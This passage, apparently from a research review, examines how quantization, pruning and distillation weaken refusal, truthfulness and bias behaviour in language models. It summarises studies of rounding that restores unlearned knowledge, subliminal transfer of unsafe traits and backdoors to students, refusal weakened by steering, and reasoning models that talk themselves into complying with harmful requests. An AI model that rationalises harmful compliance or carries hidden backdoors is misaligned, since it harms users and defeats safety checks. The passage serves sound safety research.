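Rounding weights to 2 bits also damages a model differently than rounding them to 4 bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, studied factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B after GPTQ. When the 4-bit model gave a wrong answer, the right one was usually still among its top five candidates. At 2 bits, the right answer ranked in the thousands. Copying activations from the original model into the quantized ones restored many answers at 4 bits but not at 2, where the later layers could no longer use even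 a correct signal.

The rounding errors at 4 bits and 2 bits also differed in kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap with the main directions of the original signal was about 0.3 at 4 bits, so they resembled random noise, and about 0.8 at 2 bits. The study did not test refusal, but errors that line up with the signal could shift the signal consistently in one direction, which random noise can't do. The collapse of refusal at 2 bits may therefore not be just a stronger version of whatever happens at 4 bits.

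### Does rounding erase safety training?

Another explanation is that safety training changes each weight only slightly. According to this argument, if the change is smaller than the rounding step used in quantization, the trained and untrained weights round to the same value and the effect of the training is lost.

This is true of most individual weights but not of their sum. Take a step of 0.1 and a training change of 0.02. A weight that training moved from 0.21 to 0.23 rounds to 0.2 either way, so the change vanishes. A weight that moved from 0.234 to 0.254 crosses the boundary at 0.25 and rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.2, so its change grows to 0.1. If the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of $\delta$ crosses a boundary with probability $\delta/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the step. Here that is 20%. The average change after rounding is

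$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta=\delta$$

or 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, exactly what training put in. Rounding also adds noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\delta(\Delta-\delta)}=\sqrt{0.02\times0.08}=0.04$$

per weight, twice the size of the change itself.

Whether the effect of training survives rounding depends on how the weight changes add up. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs of size 1 and training moved every weight by 0.02 in the same direction. The total change is 200, while the rounding noise is only about 4 because independent errors largely cancel. If training instead raised 5,050 weights and lowered 4,950, the net change is only 2, which is less than the noise. Rounding is therefore a much greater risk to finely balanced changes than to small changes that work together. The calculation also fails if the original weights sit exactly on the allowed values, because rounding would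 then undo every change of 0.02.

The strongest evidence that rounding can undo training comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model further to remove particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded unlearned models to 4 bits. With methods that also try to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding. One method without that constraint ruined the model, which is the only reason it seemed to withstand rounding.

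The arithmetic allows such a reversal. A method that must suppress some facts and leave everything else intact may well make finely balanced changes to the weights, which noise can disrupt without removing the underlying knowledge. Later results show that the effect of rounding depends heavily on the unlearning method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised one measure of retained knowledge from 0 to 71 for SimNPO, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, retained knowledge fell after rounding on all four measures. The rounding step alone could hardly explain such different outcomes unless the methods changed the weights by very different amounts.

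Prosvirnin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a copy of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove its refusal direction. The edited model scored 0.593 at separating harmful from harmless requests, compared with 0.973 for the unedited model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score to 0.679, and they suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. But most of the edit survived, since rounding closed less than a quarter of the gap and barely changed the model's behaviour. The share of harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of nine replies out of 313, and the model still refused nothing.

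The evidence doesn't fit the idea that rounding erases ordinary refusal training. If it did, 4-bit models should generally become more compliant, but Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. Adding the rounding error with its sign reversed should also strengthen refusal, because it would exaggerate the change made by training. Estimated refusal rose in Qwen2.5-3B but fell in Llama-3.2-3B. Rounding may remove some of the safety training in particular models, but these results fit better with noise that can push refusal in either direction.

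## Safety behaviour in distilled models

Distillation trains the student model, whereas quantization and pruning alter a model that has already been trained. This training may overwrite refusals the student already had. The student may also learn to refuse from the teacher, or pick up the teacher's faults, such as helping with harmful requests.

A distilled model's safety behaviour depends partly on what the student was before distillation. Nvidia made its Minitron students by pruning the teacher, so they start with whatever refusal behaviour remains after pruning. Many other students are separate chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and some are base models that have had no safety training. A low refusal rate after distillation may therefore mean that the student lost its earlier refusal behaviour or that it never learned to refuse.

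| Student before distillation | Refusals at the start | Meaning of a low refusal rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from the teacher | the teacher's, damaged by pruning | distillation did not repair the damage |
| Separate chat model | its own | training overwrote them |
| Base model | few or none | the student did not inherit the teacher's |

To find out whether distillation overwrote a chat model's refusals, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour before and after distillation. Comparing it with the teacher would also pick up differences that existed before distillation.

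### Harmless training can overwrite refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) makes this comparison for three chat models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each student learned from a larger chat model of the same family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data was Dolly, which contains about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. The training loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities.

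The students trained with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns an addition to them:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, with a width of 8 in this study. If $W_0$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, the student learns 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

Budathoki and colleagues trained two copies of each student, one with its usual chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the reply) and one on plain text. They then tested both with the template. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and HarmBench that succeeded. The last column comes from ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers, without a teacher.

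| Student | Test | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template | Fine-tuned with chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
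| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Every student became less safe after distillation with the chat template, although none complied with more than 6% of AdvBench's blunt requests. Much of this loss seems to have had little to do with the teacher, since training without one (last column) did just as much damage to Qwen2.5-3B, and to Gemma-2-2B on SORRY-Bench. The clearest sign that the teacher had an extra effect is Llama-3.2-3B's HarmBench result, which was 39.8% with a teacher and 22.5% without.

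Budathoki and colleagues name the student's chat template as the main cause, but their follow-up test doesn't fit this explanation well. Gemma-2-2B's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the template and 16.9% when only the teacher did, and it reached 51.4% only when both did. Perhaps a teacher given a different format supplies probabilities that keep the student close to its original behaviour, or perhaps mismatched students learn less.

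Plain-text training also preserves less of the student's safety than the table suggests, because part of the safety loss appears only on plain-text prompts. When tested without the chat template, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. The plain-text students also gained less from distillation. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain-text training, compared with 30.2 with the chat template.

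The refusal direction moved much further after training with the chat template than after plain-text training. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama, compared with 0.97 or more after plain-text training. The plain-text Llama student's HarmBench rate still rose by 17.6 points, even though the model kept its refusal direction (0.97) and its separation of harmful from harmless prompts. As with quantization, a model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

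The size of Llama's loss is uncertain. A student trained half on plain text and half with the template had a HarmBench rate of 23.1%, lower than students trained entirely on either format, which suggests that results vary between training runs. The study also used only one harmless dataset, trained only with LoRA, and relied on automatic judges to score the replies.

### Training on a safe teacher's refusals

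Students can become easier to jailbreak even when their training data consists almost entirely of refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, where they used LoRA to train three chat models on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 risky prompts in ten languages. GPT-4o judged the students' replies to MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages.

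The researchers later repeated the training with only the teacher's simple refusals. The table gives the share of unsafe replies on MultiJail, with accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems in brackets. The teacher gave unsafe replies 3.1% of the time.

| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% (70.4%) | 13.9% (62.6%) | 5.9% (61.5%) |
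| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% (60.6%) | 21.6% (53.0%) | 12.0% (55.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% (92.1%) | 8.3% (87.5%) | 4.0% (87.7%) |

Repeated training runs confirmed the safety losses in Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's 1.4-point rise in unsafe replies was not significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA also made it less safe, with 19.8% of its replies unsafe. Unsafe replies also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B and 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B, but by only 0.9 in Qwen3-14B.

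Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may act together. The best supported is the content of the training answers. An automatic judge classified only 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing outright. A student model that copies boundary answers learns to engage with risky prompts, but it isn't trained on the reasoning that kept the teacher's answers safe. Removing the boundary answers reversed the loss of safety in Llama and Qwen and more than halved it in Gemma.

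This test has two weaknesses. Removing the boundary answers also made the training set much smaller, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the same number of answers at random. A student trained only on simple refusals may also refuse more requests of every kind. Neither MultiJail nor GSM8K measures over-refusal, so the lower rates of unsafe replies may come from refusing more requests overall rather than from better judgement.

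Another proposed cause is forgetting, in which narrow training erases older abilities. The students' GSM8K accuracy fell, so they did forget something. But Llama and Qwen became safer when trained on simple refusals, even though they lost about as much mathematical ability. Forgetting on this scale is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe, though it might explain why Gemma still became less safe.

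The researchers also suggest that the students amplified the teacher's weaknesses, but this suggestion has the least support. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the prompts and the Gemma student to 21.6%, so most of the student's failures came on prompts that the teacher handled safely. Showing amplification would require finding that students fail especially often on the prompts or topics where the teacher failed.

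Giving the student model more detailed information from the teacher may not help preserve safety. In *To Distill or Not to Distill* (2025), an anonymous paper cited by Zhang and colleagues, distilling from the teacher's probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than distilling from its answers alone.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits that its answers don't visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

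1. The experimenter gives a model an instruction such as "You love owls", which makes it the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the sequences and becomes the student.
4. The experimenter asks the student about animals. It names owls more often than a student that trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

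Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started training from different random weights. Their theoretical argument explains why a shared starting point should matter. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_T=\theta_0+\mathbf a$. If one small training step changes the student's weights by $\mathbf b$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

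$$\lVert\theta_0+\mathbf b-\theta_T\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_0-\theta_T\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf b\rVert^2-2\,\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b$$

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the student moves closer to the teacher whenever $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b$ is positive and the step is small enough.

A simplified calculation shows why the product should be positive. For a given prompt, let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\mathbf a$. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with step size $\eta$, its weights change by $\mathbf b=\eta J^{\top}J\mathbf a$, and so

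$$\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b=\eta\,\lVert J\mathbf a\rVert^2\ge 0$$

This holds for any prompt, including a list of numbers. The product is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the teacher's answer to that prompt.

In a toy model with two weights, both affect the number sequences equally, but only the second affects the model's preference for owls. Raising the teacher's second weight by 0.1 strengthens that preference and shifts its numbers by 0.1. When a student with the same starting weights trains to match those numbers, gradient descent raises both weights by 0.05, because they affect the numbers equally. The student therefore acquires half the teacher's added preference for owls from numbers alone. In a student with different starting weights, the weights that correct the numbers may not affect the preference for owls, and $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b$ can have either sign.

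This argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but an instruction such as "You love owls" doesn't change them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* and found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to an untrained copy reproduced the preference, and undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference. Refusal also depends largely on one direction in the activations, so it could plausibly transfer in the same way.

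Later work has relaxed, but not removed, the condition that teacher and student share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student of a neutral teacher did.

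| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row contains far more such students than chance would produce, but the effect is tiny. Between Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, the median gain was 1.9 points. A smaller student cannot start from exactly the same weights as its teacher, so subliminal transfer should usually be weak when distillation is used for compression. Students made by pruning the teacher keep many of its weights and may be more exposed, but Tang and colleagues did not test any.

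A student can acquire part of its teacher's preference from just the overall frequencies of the numbers the teacher generates. When Tang and colleagues replaced those numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the usual preference, while students from OLMo, another family of open models, acquired only 5 to 36%. Preferences passed more consistently, and with less training, when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

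Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a love of owls. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting and 20.0 in another after students trained on filtered data from an unsafe teacher, though the results varied widely between training runs. The students' MMLU score fell only from 68.4% to 65.7%, and their GSM8K score rose, so an ability test would not have revealed the problem. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a backdoor (harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack can also transfer, but finds that whether they do depends on the exact set-up.

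### How much weakened refusal passes to the student

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher's weakened refusal transfers to its student. They weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from the activations. Each weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same chat model on those answers. They also trained a control student on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

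The transfer ratio compares the student's loss of safety with the teacher's:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's attack rate}-\text{control student's attack rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's attack rate}-\text{unaltered teacher's attack rate}}$$

The attack rate is the percentage of 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that produced an unsafe reply. If weakening raises the teacher's rate by 79 points, from 4% to 83%, and the student's rate is 41%, 35 points above the control's 6%, the ratio is 35/79, or 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the student's rate exceeded the control's by as much as the teacher's rate rose.

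| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama-2's student stayed almost as safe as the control until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen2.5's student became steadily less safe. König and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger safety training in Llama-2. They argue that a lack of signal cannot explain Llama-2's resistance, because Qwen2.5 showed transfer at the same steering strengths. But the strength multiplies each model's own steering direction, which may be longer in one model than in the other, so the same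 strength may not steer both models equally. It is fairer to compare students whose teachers had similar rates of unsafe responses, and Llama-2's student still did better on that comparison. Its rate was 5% when its teacher's was 45%, while Qwen2.5's student had a rate of 25% when its teacher's was 59%.

The experiment shows that a student can lose refusal by training on a steered teacher's answers to harmless prompts, but not that the transfer is subliminal. The filter removed repetitive or broken answers, but not those with visible effects of the steering, such as fewer warnings or a more eager tone, from which a student could learn compliance in the ordinary way. The experiment also lacked a control that steered the teacher in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher has this effect. At the highest steering strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's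 replies to the test prompts were broken, which makes the result at that strength less reliable.

The student models here were copies of their teachers, so the figures are probably closer to a worst case than to what ordinary compression would produce. In practice, the risk is greatest when the teacher comes from the same model family as the student and has had its refusals weakened by an earlier edit.

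### Do students copy mistakes more readily than correct answers?

A teacher with intact refusals still makes some mistakes, and students seem to learn these disproportionately. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small networks for images, sound and text. They measured how much more a student agreed with its teacher than control networks that had not learned from that teacher did, separately for items the teacher got right and items it got wrong.

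When distillation clearly made the student more like the teacher, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. In one image experiment, it rose by about 12 points on the mistakes and by much less on the correct answers. The effect was negligible when the teacher had fitted its training data almost perfectly. In several experiments, a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability improved accuracy more than the real teacher did.

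Part of the asymmetry arises because two good networks already agree on most items that one of them gets right, which leaves little room for distillation to increase agreement on those items. Suppose a control network agrees with the teacher on 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 40% of its mistakes. If distillation removes half of the remaining disagreement in both groups, agreement rises by 2.5 percentage points on the correct answers and by 30 on the mistakes, even though the student has no special tendency to copy errors.

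Distillation is still a practical concern because, when a student already refuses most harmful requests, copying the teacher can change its behaviour mainly where the teacher fails to refuse. But the study's only language models were tiny ones trained on Shakespeare, and it did not test refusal, so its figures can't be used to predict how many lapses a chat model would inherit.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

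The most widely studied distilled models come from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and applied no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), five started as base models and the 70-billion-parameter one started as a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Researchers can therefore use only the 70-billion-parameter model to test whether the training overwrote existing refusals.

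*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this model with the Llama model it was built on and found it less safe in English tests. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range of prohibited requests (AIR-Bench) | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
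| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Llama was already far from safe on these tests, and most of the losses were moderate, but the share of safe answers on misuse of code fell by 27 points. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2.4% to 4.4%, so the model did not simply become more willing to answer everything. When both models gave unsafe answers, automatic raters found the distilled model's answers more helpful to the person asking. Better reasoning can therefore make unsafe answers more harmful even if their number stays the same.

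Tests of the same pair in Chinese gave a different result. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found that refusals of risky questions rose from 52.5% in Llama to 55.1% in the distilled model, and harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. However, accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%. Distillation may have taught the student safer answers to Chinese questions, through R1's Chinese examples, while overwriting some of its refusals in English.

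Zhang and colleagues also compare the five smaller models with chat models, which they describe as the starting points, but DeepSeek started from base models. The comparisons therefore show whether a distilled model is safer than an available alternative, but not how distillation changed its safety. Four of the six distilled models scored lower at identifying risky content. Harmful replies were rarer in four of the six and slightly more common in the other two, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

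Other reasoning models that did start from safety-trained chat models show a larger loss. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including R1-distilled ones, on 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests. The comparison models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models with 60 to 95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these rates include some mildly harmful replies. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, was made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only about 1,000 reasoning examples.

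The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95 to 99% as unsafe. But their written reasoning often included an innocent explanation for the request, for example that somebody asking how to steal credit card details might be a security professional. Such explanations appeared in 20 to 60% of the successful attacks. In s1.1-7B, training had also shifted the activations strongly along a direction linked to compliance. Training had mainly disrupted the link between recognising harm and refusing, and as few as 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusal rates to above 95%.

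Yong and Bach found the same problem in models trained only by reinforcement learning, which had no teacher's answers to copy. This agrees with Budathoki and colleagues' result for fine-tuning without a teacher. Almost any further training that contains no refusals can make a chat model refuse less, and distillation is a common form of such training.

### Training models to reason more briefly

Some developers train a reasoning model to write shorter reasoning, which saves computing time but leaves the model the same size. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, report that "distillation" with the L1 method lowered Qwen3-8B's share of safe HarmBench replies from 68.8% to 58.8%. Its completion rate for harmful tasks that require tools rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. Meanwhile, its accuracy on multilingual exam questions improved from 65.9% to 68.2%, so an ability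 test would not have revealed the drop in safety.

But L1 trains a model by reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on the length of its reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of learning from a teacher model. Some of the loss may occur without training. Adding "Be concise." to the prompt lowered the unmodified Qwen3-8B's safe share to 63.0%, although its replies to these requests became longer. VeriThinker, which the study also classes as distillation, lowered the safe share of the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model only from 30.5% to 29.5%.

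## Truthfulness, social bias and moral judgement after compression

Compression may change how often a model states falsehoods or relies on stereotypes, even if the model still refuses harmful requests. These behaviours are harder to measure than refusal because a false answer can have several causes and researchers disagree about how to score bias.

A single accuracy score combines different kinds of false answer. The model may lack the fact. It may strongly favour a wrong answer, which is worse for the user because the answer shows no sign of doubt. Or it may represent the truth internally but state something else, for example because the prompt tells it to lie.

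### Which facts a model loses

Wu and colleagues tested factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B after compressing them with eleven quantization and pruning methods at several strengths. Their main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, which they split into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Before compression, Llama was about 30 points more accurate on the most popular subjects than on the rest.

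Compressed models usually remained most accurate on popular subjects, but they also lost a larger share of their original accuracy there. On PopQA, retention (the share of original accuracy a model kept) was higher for the least popular subjects than for the most popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. With three of the four 4-bit methods, retention for each popularity group stayed within 5.3 points of the overall figure. Pruning in the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns had a much larger effect, with retention for the least popular subjects 23 to 40 points above the overall figure. This trend was weaker on another test, Head-to-Tail, where it appeared in 82 of 105 combinations.

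Guessing can produce this pattern even if compression doesn't protect obscure facts better. Suppose an original model answers 45% of questions about popular subjects correctly and 15% of those about obscure ones, and 6 points of each figure come from lucky guesses, such as naming a common occupation. If compression removes half of the model's knowledge in both groups and leaves the guessing intact, accuracy falls to 25.5% and 10.5%. The model then retains 57% of its original accuracy on popular subjects and 70% on obscure ones, although it has lost the same share of its knowledge of both. The questions are also ranked by the popularity of their subject, not the frequency of their answer, and the latter may matter separately.

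At the same nominal compression strength, the loss of accuracy varied widely by method and model. At 2 bits, Llama's accuracy fell from 26.0% to 12.3% with AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from learned codebooks, and to less than 2% with the three other methods. Removing a quarter of the layers left Llama with 2.3% accuracy, and Qwen and Gemma with about 14%.

### Confidence in newly wrong answers

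Even mild compression (4-bit GPTQ, 30% Wanda pruning or the removal of 5% of the layers) made 22 to 35% of the previously correct PopQA answers wrong. To the extent that overall accuracy held steady, other answers must have changed from wrong to right. The original model was therefore probably unsure of many of the "lost" facts.

Wu and colleagues measured how confident the compressed models were in these newly wrong answers. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, they define confidence as

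$$\mathrm{Conf}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.27 and the confidence is its cube root, 0.65. The researchers then used a fifth of the questions to rescale the confidence values, so that about half of the answers with a confidence of 0.5 should be correct.

Under mild and moderate compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was between 0.4 and 0.6. If the rescaling holds, these values indicate substantial doubt. But they are still well above Llama's overall accuracy of 26%, so anyone using confidence to catch errors would miss many. Llama was also somewhat more confident in wrong answers about popular subjects, by a factor of up to 1.20 with 4-bit GPTQ, but this pattern weakened or reversed in several Qwen builds.

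The clearest case of confident error is Llama at 2 bits with OmniQuant, a method that tunes the rounding by training. Its median confidence stayed around 0.4 even though it answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. With 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ, accuracy collapsed just as badly, but confidence fell to almost zero, which better matched the accuracy. Expected calibration error, a common measure of reliability, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can improve even as a model becomes useless. For example, a model that is right 1% of the time with 1% confidence has an error of zero.

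### Prompts that tell a model to lie

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quantized models state the truth and whether a prompt can stop them from doing so. Chat models of 7 to 72 billion parameters labelled statements as true or false. Some statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, while others contained "not" or joined two claims with "and" or "or". Another 4,450 statements covered common knowledge and included ambiguous or disputed claims. The table shows accuracy for three of the models. Guessing would score about 50%.

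| Model | Build | Plain | "Not" | "And" | "Or" | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| | 2-bit AQLM, one codebook | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| | 2-bit AQLM, two codebooks | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 | 78.5 |
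| | 4-bit AWQ | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| | 2-bit AQLM, one codebook | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

Most 4-bit builds stayed close to the original. The main exception is the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on statements with "and", while the GPTQ build of the same model lost nothing there. The AWQ build still judged 94% of the plain statements correctly, so the damage was mostly to its ability to combine facts. At 2 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model held up much better than the 8-billion one. Fu and colleagues write that using two codebooks reduced the damage to the smaller model, but their figures show the opposite, both here and on TruthfulQA.

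In the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the best answer on 38.6% of questions at full precision, about 36% at 4 bits and 31 to 32% at 2 bits. The drop at 4 bits was about 18 of 817 questions. When the models wrote their own answers, GPT-4o judged 60.1% of the original model's answers true, and this share barely changed in three of the four quantized versions, at 59 to 60%.

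Although the truth rate was stable, the share of informative answers rose from 27.5% for the original model to 44.2% for the one-codebook build at 2 bits. The instructions told the model to answer only if it was certain and otherwise to say "I have no comment", a reply that counts as truthful but uninformative. The 2-bit build may have been less cautious or worse at following the instruction, and the truth rate can't distinguish between the two.

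Fu and colleagues also placed an instruction to be honest, neutral or deceptive before each true-or-false question. They wrote one instruction of each kind and had GPT-4o reword each one five times, for 18 in total. For example, the deceptive ones told the model that it was an assistant that always lies. Honest and neutral instructions gave stable results, but deceptive ones often made the models give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly.

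The instruction overturned correct answers at full precision as well as at 4 and 2 bits, so the experiment doesn't show that quantization makes models easier to prompt into false answers. To show that, the instruction would have to overturn clearly more correct answers in a quantized model than in its original. Fu and colleagues leave the effect of quantization on this weakness to future work.

The models' internal activations still differed between true and false statements while the models were lying. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the answer, using five topics, and tested it on a sixth. In both Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ build, the classifier was almost always right in the later layers, whichever instruction the model had received, so the 4-bit build evidently retained the information. However, a classifier can pick up information that the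 model doesn't use, and this build had lost little accuracy anyway. At 2 bits, where Zhou and colleagues found that correct answers often ranked in the thousands, false statements are more likely to come from lost knowledge.

### Bias flips in quantized models

Studies of social bias after compression have disagreed from the start. Early work on BERT and similar small models found that quantization reduced bias in one case and had mixed effects in another. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2 and Tulu-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its main lesson, according to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), is that pruning can make a model's output less toxic but more stereotyped. *Beyond Perplexity* covered only three quantization settings.

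*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compares ten chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized versions. The 13 tests contain about 86,000 questions. Nine tests have fixed answer options, and the other four require free-text answers, which Llama Guard classified as safe or unsafe.

Many answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. The flips made up 13 to 14% of answers on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% on a test designed to elicit biased statements over several turns of conversation.

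Flips were 3 to 11 times as common among uncertain answers as among confident ones. For a question with $K$ options and probabilities $p_k$, Hua and colleagues measure uncertainty by the normalised entropy

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of one option and 1 when all are equally likely. Answers below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most tests, and answers above 0.66 flipped 10 to 20% of the time. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped. That supports a causal link, although the training may have changed other things too. The finding agrees with what Dutta and colleagues reported about margins on ability tests.

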